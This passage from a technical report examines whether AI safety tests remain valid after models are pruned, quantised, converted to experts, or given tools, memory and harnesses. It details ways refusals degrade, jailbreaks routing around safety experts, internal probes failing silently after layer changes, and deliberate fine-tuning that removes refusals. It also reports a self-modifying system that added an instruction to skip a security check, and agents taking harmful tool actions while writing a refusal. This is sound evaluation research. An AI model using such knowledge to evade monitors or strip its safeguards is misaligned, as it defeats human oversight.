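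The effect of such pruning seems to depend on what the model learned beforehand. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports a similar experiment, in which the testers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers made safety-trained models refuse more often and models without safety training refuse less often. This makes sense if pruning only makes the harmful answer less likely, since a model that has learned to refuse would then tend to refuse, while one that hasn't would produce something else.

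### Approximating activations

A company can also make a model cheaper to run by approximating its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a text. The serving software can set small activations to zero and skip the multiplications that use them, or store activations in fewer bits. To run a model on encrypted text, engineers replace some of the network's functions with polynomials, which take much less computation to evaluate on encrypted data.

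Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, tested seven such techniques. They left the weights at full precision and did no retraining, so any change in behaviour came from the approximation. They used 520 harmful requests and measured general ability by perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

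| Approximation | Perplexity | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| Smallest 10% of activations set to zero | 8.05 | 5.00% |
| Smallest 25% set to zero | 8.09 | 28.85% |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 8.57 | 57.12% |
| Eight-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 9.56 | 41.92% |
| Four-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 10.35 | 55.19% |
| Polynomial functions (BOLT) | 15.81 | 35.76% |

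The row for 25% is the clearest case of refusals falling while general ability held, at least as far as perplexity measures ability. Perplexity alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong, though the model now answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests. When the researchers set 90% of the activations to zero, perplexity rose above 200 and the unsafe response rate fell almost to zero, because the model could no longer write usable answers.

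Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the activations of ten models and looked for the amount that most damaged safety. That amount raised Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe response rate to 69%. They say the noise had almost no effect on ordinary use, which is hard to accept for this model because its perplexity rose to 14.79. The claim fits some of their other models better. Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsafe response rate rose from 1.3% to 56.7% while its perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91, and Qwen2.5-32B's unsafe response rate rose from 0% to 37.5% while its perplexity rose from 5.74 to 5.81. These results are for the most damaging noise level, and a real approximation may do much less harm.

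The researchers trace the problem to how the network separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts produced activations that clustered together, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52. With approximation, the similarity fell to 0.40 and the activations overlapped with those of harmless prompts. The later layers may then process harmful prompts much like harmless ones.

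Noise in roughly the first four to seven layers caused most of the damage, while noise in the last layers caused very little. This may be consistent with evidence that refusal depends on the middle layers, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, including those that produce the refusal.

As a remedy, the same researchers propose that the developer of the original model add similar noise during safety training. In their tests, models trained this way kept refusing under several kinds of approximation. A company that only downloads the model has to hope that the developer did this, or repeat the safety training itself.

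### Lower precision

Engineers who quantise a model often check only the quality of its answers, but this can miss a loss of safety. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 lower-precision versions of six models, with up to seven billion weights, against their originals. In ten of the quantised versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while answer quality improved or fell by no more than about two points. The largest fall was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B made with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the four-bit weights. Its answers scored 8 points higher than the original's on BERTScore, which measures similarity to reference answers.

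The damage varied by quantisation method. Seven of the ten cases were among the 11 versions made with GPTQ or a related method, AWQ. In the six versions that used Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on personal computers, refusals changed by less than three points, as scored by a judge model. A test record that says only "four-bit" is therefore too vague.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) examined fewer models with much better controls and found that harmful compliance rose in some cases and fell in others after quantization. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful continuations to 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at four bits. In the other test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a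 supplied opening. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at four bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

The four-bit Llama hadn't become better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, although that comparison was exploratory.

A natural explanation for all this is that a tiny rounding error can turn a borderline refusal into compliance by changing the first word of the response. Kaya found that this does happen, even at eight bits, where rounding hardly affects how well the model predicts text. For Llama-3.2-3B, about 57 of the 562 requests got a different label after eight-bit rounding, but the changes went in both directions, leaving a net difference of about seven requests. A few refusals that turned into harmful answers would therefore be real changes, but they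 wouldn't show that the model as a whole had become less safe.

The larger shifts at four bits need another explanation. Rounding adds an error E to a weight matrix W, so the four-bit model uses W + E. Kaya built six versions of each model with errors the same size as E but in a shuffled or random pattern. On average, these changed compliance by +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, neither clearly different from zero. Reversing the error, to give W − E, moved both estimates in the opposite direction from the real four-bit model. So the direction of the change seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding. The evidence is weaker for Llama because the three shuffled versions alone produced about half of the real shift.

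With half the error added (W + E/2), Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points, although its ability to predict text had hardly changed. This supports Kadadekar's warning against relying on quality checks. In this case, the change those checks would have missed was an increase in refusals.

The two studies disagree about nominally the same model. Kadadekar reports that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by about 23 points after AWQ and 21 points after GPTQ. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ, and about five points less compliance with GPTQ. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreak prompts, which may account for some of the difference. They also made their four-bit files with different software, so the rounding errors differed. Both papers are single-author preprints, and neither result is a safe basis for predicting how another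 file would behave, so a company has to compare the exact file it plans to serve with the original.

### Converting a model to experts

When a developer converts a model by copying one block into several identical experts, the converted model can give exactly the same answers as the original. Any change in its safety then comes from the training that follows. Sun and colleagues used this kind of conversion to add safety experts, and they ran two controls. They trained the unconverted models on the same safety data, and they trained the converted models in a single stage instead of training the experts first and then the router. The table shows the average unsafe response rate over four sets of harmful requests, counting as unsafe only the answers that GPT-4o gave the worst possible score.

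| Model | Original | Trained, not converted | Converted, one stage | Converted, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2% | 15.7% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 10.2% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.5% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.3% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.8% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 8.2% |

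Most of the improvement came from the safety data. Conversion with one-stage training did better than training alone for three models and worse for the other three, so the expert structure on its own contributed little. Two-stage training gave the lowest rate every time, probably because it taught the router to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The models mostly kept their general ability, and the experts seem to have helped. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.2% both before and after the two-stage conversion, but 63.8% when Sun and colleagues trained it without converting it. After conversion, five of the six models did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 96.4% to 82.0%. Training without conversion lowered the scores slightly more for every model, so the safety data is a more likely cause than the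 new structure.

The router can also weaken refusals. Suppose some experts in a model have learned to refuse and others have had little safety training. The model refuses a plainly worded harmful request when the router sends it to the first group, but rewording the request can send it to the second group, and the model then answers.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for such experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B and Mixtral-8x7B. They paired harmful requests that the model refused with jailbreak versions that succeeded, and gave each expert a score:

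Δ = P(active | jailbreak version) − P(active | refused version)

An expert that is active for 55% of the successful jailbreaks and 30% of the refused requests scores 0.25. A high score means the model uses that expert more when a jailbreak succeeds than when it refuses.

The same researchers found that ordinary safety training, which adjusts all the weights at once, can leave these experts unchanged. The model learns to route harmful requests to other experts, and its unsafe response rate falls. When the researchers restored the original routing, most of that improvement disappeared. Their own method first holds the router fixed and trains the high-scoring experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route a jailbreak like the plain version of the same request. The trained models used the high-scoring experts about as often as before, which suggests that the training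 changed those experts rather than routing requests around them.

The study shows a risk in modifying these models later. If a model's refusals depend on its router sending inputs away from certain experts, an engineer who retrains the router or removes some of the other experts could restore the unsafe behaviour without adding any harmful training data. The study doesn't measure the effect of adding experts to a model built without them, because the models it tested had experts from the start.

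### Adding an image encoder

There is much less evidence about the effects of adding vision. Si and colleagues tested LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, a language model with an image encoder attached, on harmful requests that combine text and images. It gave unsafe answers to 17.1% of them. This rate can't be compared with the 22.8% for the text-only Mistral-7B, because the two figures come from different tests.

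Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-Chat refused less often after training on LLaVA-Instruct, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after result. This suggests the training that accompanies an image encoder can weaken refusals, whatever the encoder itself does. The encoder may add a separate problem. If a model learned to refuse from written examples, a harmful request in a photograph may produce activations unlike any in its safety training.

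Si and colleagues removed some of LLaVA's weights, choosing them with the same text-based procedure they used for Mistral-7B, and left the image encoder unchanged. The unsafe response rate on the image test fell from 17.1% to 1.96%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.0% to 26.3%. Unsafe answers to text and to images therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights in the language model, so safety work on one may carry over to the other.

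### Separating the new structure from the retraining

A developer who changes a model's structure usually retrains it too, and either step can change its refusals, so it can be hard to tell which one did. The studies of activation approximation and lower precision avoid this problem because they involved no retraining. Dhoka and colleagues tested their models before and after retraining, and found that removing layers reduced refusals and that the retraining data determined how far refusals recovered. Sun and colleagues separated the two effects by giving an unconverted model the same training. *Q-resafe* (2025) compares quantisation with and without fine-tuning, and varies the fine-tuning data from ordinary instructions to openly harmful ones.

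Product releases rarely allow such a comparison. If an outside tester found that DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp refused less often than its predecessor, they couldn't tell whether the new attention or the retraining was responsible. The developer could find out with fairly little compute by saving the edited model before retraining and running the refusal tests on it. Training an unedited copy as a control takes much more compute for a large model.

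Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The largest were Qwen2.5-32B and Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion. Larger models may keep their refusals better because they have more redundancy, but these experiments don't settle the question. Developers of frontier models have published few safety tests that compare a model before and after a structural change.

These studies also measured behaviour much more than dangerous capability, and none tested whether a changed model could give more or less help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Performance in mathematics and function calling collapsed when Dhoka and colleagues removed layers, which suggests that a heavily pruned model would be less able to give such help, at least until someone retrained it. A developer who retrains a model to recover lost skills, as NVIDIA did for software engineering, can't assume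 that its dangerous capabilities stayed low.

### Tests that read the output

A test that sends a prompt and scores the answer still runs after any of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. But the scoring may become less accurate. A classifier can mistake broken text for a harmless answer, as happened in Xu and colleagues' pruning experiments, and a search for refusal phrases can count the same text as compliance.

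Small details of the test also matter more when a model is slow to comply. In Kaya's main test, 85% of the four-bit Qwen2.5-3B's answers reached the 128-token limit, and many broke off just as the model began to comply. The judge model found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers. Kaya labelled the answers personally and found harm in 38%, so the human labels aren't independent ratings. Still, testers should read a sample of the changed model's answers before they trust a judge that worked well on the old model.

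Stored jailbreak prompts that were optimised against the old weights may fail on the new network even if it is no better at refusing. To find out how well the changed model resists the attack, the tester has to optimise new prompts against it.

### Probes and monitors that read the inside

Some companies and researchers also watch a model's activations directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something in them, such as whether a prompt is harmful. In its simplest form, it takes the list of numbers h from one layer and computes a score

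s = w · h + b

where training on labelled prompts has set the values of w and b. The monitor flags the prompt if s is above a threshold. All of this depends on the layer continuing to represent harmful prompts in the same way.

Dhoka and colleagues removed layers 12 and 13 (counting from zero) from Llama-3.2-1B and renumbered the rest, so the old layer 14 became layer 12. A probe attached to layer 12 of the original model would, if its settings were kept, now read the output of the old layer 14. The software would report no error because both layers output the same number of values. If a change altered that number, the probe would fail immediately, which is safer because someone would notice.

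A probe can also fail when it is attached to the right layer. For example, harmful prompts might score about 1 and harmless ones about −3, with a threshold of 0. If a change in precision lowers every score by 1.5, harmful prompts score about −0.5 and the monitor misses them. The two groups are still just as far apart, so lowering the threshold fixes the problem. But if the groups have begun to overlap, as they did in the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat under approximation, no threshold separates them well, and the operator has to train a new probe, possibly on another layer.

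An internal measurement that stays nearly the same after the change may no longer be a good guide to behaviour. Kadadekar measured the direction associated with refusal in 17 full-precision and four-bit versions of the models. In every four-bit version, even those whose refusal rate had fallen by dozens of points, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original. A monitor that checked only whether this direction was intact would have passed all of them.

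Kaya measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along its refusal direction. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, this measurement wasn't significantly correlated with behaviour. It fell by 0.80 in the four-bit version, which had become more likely to continue harmful answers. It also fell by 0.66 in a version with random errors and by 0.61 in one with another four-bit format, but neither of those became more compliant.

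Safety training can also make an internal monitor obsolete. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually switched off the neurons that four models relied on to refuse, while training the models to refuse by other means. The models became much harder to jailbreak, but a monitor that measured only the original neurons would have been tracking a part of the network no longer needed for refusal.

Interpretability tools that translate activations into readable concepts have the same limitation. *Silent Alarm* (2026) presents one that compares how models at different levels of precision recognise danger, and suggests that it could work for other changes to the weights, provided someone can obtain a reading from the changed model. After an architecture change, that may require rebuilding the tool.

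Before relying on a monitor again, the operator should run labelled prompts through the changed model, refit the probe, set a new threshold, and measure missed detections and false alarms on prompts the probe wasn't trained on. The operator should also compare the monitor's readings with the model's answers. The old error rates describe the monitor on the old network, even if the new model answers ordinary questions in almost the same way.

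## Giving the same weights new tools, longer context or more computing time

The customer-service company can also extend what its product does without changing any weights. It could connect the model to its order database, let it issue refunds and keep notes on each customer, or give it more computing time for difficult complaints. This is capability expansion without retraining, and a hash of the weights file can't reveal it because the file doesn't change.

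### Forms of expansion

A language model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Permissions determine which requests the software will carry out. If the company changes the model's database access from read-only to read-and-write, the model may write the same mistaken request as before, but the software will now carry it out and alter a customer's account. A test that scored only written answers didn't measure the effects of such a mistake.

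A tool that runs code lets the model build other tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a results page from a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks, describes a trial in which Astra could run its own programs while playing unfamiliar games. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and model moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

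Retrieval gives a model information that it didn't learn in training. Software searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the model's context before the model answers. Suppose the company's March tests found that the model knew too little chemistry to help make a nerve agent. Those tests covered only what the model could answer from its weights, so the finding is much less secure once the model has a search tool that reaches the chemistry literature. Retrieval doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Reynolds cites legal-research products that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

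Assistants with long-term memory retrieve facts about the user from earlier sessions. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), they often insert these facts into the context as a flat list. A standard safety test starts with no history, so its context doesn't include these facts.

A longer context lets a model work on a whole contract or code base at once. Some ways of extending the context alter the network, but an operator can also raise a limit or have the software summarise older text when space runs out (compaction). Inputs can then be longer than those used in testing, so a model that refused a harmful request in a one-paragraph test may now receive the same request after 100,000 tokens of other text.

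Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much computing time they spend on it. Scores typically level off as reasoning time grows, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, but the gains before that point can be large. The TNW news article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed its published score for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from an effort level that OpenAI didn't sell. A tester using only the levels OpenAI sold would presumably have recorded a much lower score.

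A surrounding program, often called a scaffold or harness, can break a task into steps, call the model for each one, check the results and retry. A test that sends single prompts can't measure how much this helps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the task in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. If the program detects every error and gives the model one more try at that step, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 95% of the time. Real programs miss some errors, and a model may repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

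Some programs also revise themselves. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment in which a self-modifying system added a lasting instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A company that runs such a system may serve an untested configuration even though its engineers changed nothing.

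### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's scores with two programs. The standard program gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other program, the Provider Adapter, uses context management designed by OpenAI, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

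The Provider Adapter is software that connects the benchmark to OpenAI's interface. Unlike the adapters discussed elsewhere in this report, it adds nothing to the model's weights, in this case Astra's.

| Reasoning effort | Standard program | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
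| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, switching from the standard program to the Provider Adapter added 35.9 points. The Provider Adapter run at that level cost $17,332 and the standard run cost $26,098, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the standard program at maximum effort.

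OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) helps explain why. OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the official program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The program also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

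The standard program is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard program. With that program, Astra scored 62.7%. But Astra's 99.9% is more informative for a safety evaluation, because any developer can use the API features that produced it.

Outside developers also build their own harnesses. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its own open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games, and developers can practise on the 25 public ones.

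### Refusals with and without tools

What a model can do with tools and whether it still refuses harmful requests are separate questions. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept images, with and without tools for zooming, labelling a picture's contents, reading text and running code. The requests came from three benchmarks and paired a harmful question with an image, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. A judge model recorded whether each answer was a refusal.

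Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools on all three benchmarks. The average rate rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4's rate rose least, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo's rose most, from 38.7% to 51.3%.

The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain why tools raise the failure rate. For the five proprietary models, tools raised it by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 points with a more structured one. The content of the tools' results doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate stayed at about 34%.

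They suspect that the harmful request gets lost as tool results accumulate. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, and repeating the original request and image just before the final answer cut the failure rate by 7.6% on average. The link between tool calls and failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model controls how many calls it makes and has more reason to make them if it is going to comply. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it, which would make lost context only part of the explanation.

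Tests that read only the written answer can miss harmful actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that in 33.6% of the harmful searches models made with a retrieval tool, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. If the customer-service model issued a fraudulent refund and then wrote that it couldn't help with fraud, a judge that saw only the reply would count a refusal.

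Gringras found much smaller average effects from surrounding programs, after scoring 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions to please them). One program let the model reason in a loop with simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Before collecting the data, Gringras had set a margin of two points either way for treating scores as equivalent, and both results met that test. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference, which can happen simply because a study has too little data.

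These results don't necessarily conflict with the rise Takehi and colleagues found. Gringras's looping program offered only a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad, and the models used a tool in about 24% of the runs with available records. Only 125 of the 2,617 test items were requests a model should refuse.

A third program in the same study split each question into parts and sent them to separate copies of the model. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, but it also removed the answer options from most of those parts, so some of the drop may come from the change in format. A company can't use the average to predict what will happen to its own model, because the effect differed between models. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this program and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

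### Refusals with and without memory

Memory can weaken refusals even when everything in it is harmless. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memories of ordinary conversations about hobbies, work and future plans. They then asked harmful questions, and the memory software retrieved three memories for each one. For comparison, they used the same prompt template without any information about the user. They tested each model with five memory systems.

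| Model | Unsafe response rate without memory | Range with the five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Guo and colleagues argue that memories can make a harmful request look legitimate. In one example, the software retrieved memories of a user's hiking trips, and the model treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires. To test this, they added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness. Unsafe answers increased mainly for harmful requests related to that theme, so the content of the memories seems to matter more than their number.

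The models in this study are no longer the newest, and the sizes of the increases may differ in current ones. The way the software presents memories also affects the result, so a test with one memory format is weak evidence about another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* found that dividing the flat list into sections reduced the use of memories in unrelated conversations while preserving helpful personalisation. *PersistBench* (2026) found that prompting models to ignore memories by default reduced improper use but also suppressed helpful use. Prompting them to judge the relevance of each memory gave a better balance.

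### Capability scores as lower bounds

Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the model could do at least that well, but it may be able to do better in another configuration. A model's full ability on a test is the highest score it could get in any configuration that someone could build around its weights. Testers can try only some of these configurations, so the best score they find is a lower bound. This assumes that the successes are genuine, since a model that saw the answers during training can score above its real ability.

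New tools or memories can raise or lower an unsafe response rate, so the rate isn't a bound of this kind. The opposite results for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 suggest that safety scores more generally can move in either direction.

To get closer to a model's full ability, evaluators can give it the strongest available tools, high effort settings and repeated attempts. More effort doesn't always produce a higher score, though. With the standard program, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Evaluators can also read failed attempts to see what might help. A model that fails because it has lost its earlier plans may succeed with a better program, while one that lacks a necessary fact may need retrieval.

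Evaluators can then add a safety margin. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and its testers' best score is 20%. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the puzzle games. If a better program could also triple the hacking score, it would reach 60%, so the company should add its safeguards now. With that margin, the company would need safeguards once the measured score reached about 17%. OpenAI took a similar step when it gave GPT-5's reasoning model a precautionary "High" label in biology.

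Critics can fairly object that a lower bound never shows that a model is safe. If a test finds that a model can complete at least 20% of the tasks, the true figure could still be 90%. Adding a margin based on past gains fails when someone finds a larger gain. At low effort, changing the program raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%, while a company that had allowed for a tripling would have expected at most 52.5%.

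The best defence of testing with current tools is that a company needs only a reasonable estimate of what the model can do until the next test, not certainty about every program that anyone might write for it. If several teams build different programs around the model and its scores stop rising, a large further gain becomes less likely. Repeating the tests when better tools appear can catch some of what the first round missed. This argument is more convincing for a model that makes no progress on a task with any program than for one just below the danger threshold. It also depends on the company being able to act on a bad result. A provider that hosts the model can restrict its tools or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. For downloaded weights, the safety margin has to cover whatever tools people build for as long as they use the model.

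## When an earlier safety result still applies

The customer-service company has a safety report from March and a different adapter in May. Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, but throwing the report away would waste evidence that may still be good. The company can rely on an old result if it can defend three premises:

1. The configuration that the testers examined is the one that the company then modified.
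2. The change leaves intact whatever the result depended on, or the company can put a limit on the effect.
3. The test conditions still match the conditions of use.

If all three premises hold, the result supports the same claim about the modified model, perhaps with a wider margin of error. If one fails, the modified model may still be just as safe, but the company needs other evidence to say so. It has to check the premises separately for each result.

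### The premises applied to three changes

For an adapter swap, the first premise holds if the test record identifies the base weights, the old adapter and the settings, and the company started from exactly those. It fails if the provider has since updated the base, which a customer of a hosted model may not be able to check. The second premise probably holds for the finding that the model can't help with a nerve agent, but may well fail for the refusal rate, since even training on harmless data can weaken refusals. The third premise holds if the new adapter serves the same customers with the same system prompt, but not if the company uses it to enter a market where people write in another language.

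An architecture change can fail the first premise if the new model wasn't built from the one that was tested. DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp from a checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus that had not yet gone through post-training, so refusal tests of the finished V3.1-Terminus didn't test the model that V3.2-Exp was built from. NVIDIA did start from the finished gpt-oss-120B, so tests of that model meet the first premise for gpt-oss-puzzle-88B. But NVIDIA then pruned and retrained the model without publishing any refusal rates, which leaves the second premise in doubt. Copying one block into identical experts is an exception, because it preserves every result until training resumes. The third premise can fail because developers often change a model's attention so that customers can submit longer documents, which a test made up of short requests doesn't cover.

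When a developer gives the model a new tool, the first premise is easy to satisfy because the weights file is the same. The second usually fails for capability results, because a tool such as web search can supply knowledge or abilities that the model lacks on its own. The third also fails if the testers scored written answers and the product now takes actions.

The second premise is the hardest to defend. A company might argue that the change is small, that the parent model was well below a danger threshold, or that a spot check found no difference.

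### Small changes

An adapter may add less than 1% to the number of weights, and two versions of a system prompt may differ by a sentence, so it is natural to expect these changes to have small effects.

The size of a change, whether measured in parameters or lines of code, is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Nine rank-1 adapters were enough to make Qwen2.5-14B give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Changing which model an agent calls may take only one line of code. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites a case in which researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 in an agent that tests scientific hypotheses, and the agent's estimated false positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78.0%.

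A defender can reply that the company should measure the change in the model's output instead of its weights. This works in principle. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two versions' answers to a prompt, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. The unsafe answers are one such set, so the chance of an unsafe answer can't change by more than ε. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

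ε ≤ √(K/2)

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a whole answer, K is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If an answer has 200 tokens and the average divergence is only 0.001 per token, K is 0.2 and the limit is √0.1, or about 32 percentage points. To guarantee a change of no more than one point, the company would need a divergence of about one millionth per token. Few changes other than exact conversions are likely to meet that standard.

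Software outside the model can give a much better limit. If the refund system rejects any payment above $50, the model can't issue one for $500, whichever adapter it uses. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for AI agents that analyse data. If every run must follow one of a fixed set of analysis paths, the agent's false-positive rate can't exceed that of a rule that reports a positive whenever any of the paths would. The developer can test that rule once and then change the model or the prompts without repeating the test, as long as the paths stay the same. Such limits cover only what the software controls, so a cap on refunds doesn't stop the model from giving bad medical advice.

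### A parent model below a danger threshold

Suppose testers found that the original model could complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, and the company considers 50% dangerous. A customer-service adapter would have to add a lot of skill to reach 50%. The company can also search the training data and the new tools for anything that could add that skill.

Two good objections to this defence are that the 5% is only a lower bound on the model's full ability and that small gains can accumulate. If ten successive updates each add four points, and the company compares each version only with the one before, the last version is 40 points above the original although no single step looked alarming. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn of the same pattern across a series of open-weight releases. The company can answer both objections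 by keeping a wide margin and always measuring it from the fixed threshold. With that precaution, this seems the best of the three defences for a capability claim.

An earlier result on refusals may no longer hold after a modification. A model that refuses to explain a fraud scheme can usually explain it already, so a modification only has to change which answer the model gives. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately modified gpt-oss-120b with further training, which brought its refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving its general ability. OpenAI still judged the most dangerous versions the team could make to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. A company could therefore truthfully say that such a model was below the danger threshold, even though it would refuse almost no unsafe prompts.

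A low capability score may also result from refusals. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's adversarial training, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. An adapter that weakened refusals could raise the released model's score without teaching it any biology. Before relying on a low score, the company should check that the testers had got past the model's refusals.

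### Testing a class of modifications in advance

OpenAI ran this study because it couldn't recall the weights of gpt-oss after releasing them. Developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but a determined attacker wouldn't use that version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore calls for testing a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

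The researchers considered an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version to stop refusing requests. They made others as capable as they could in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with a browser and a command line.

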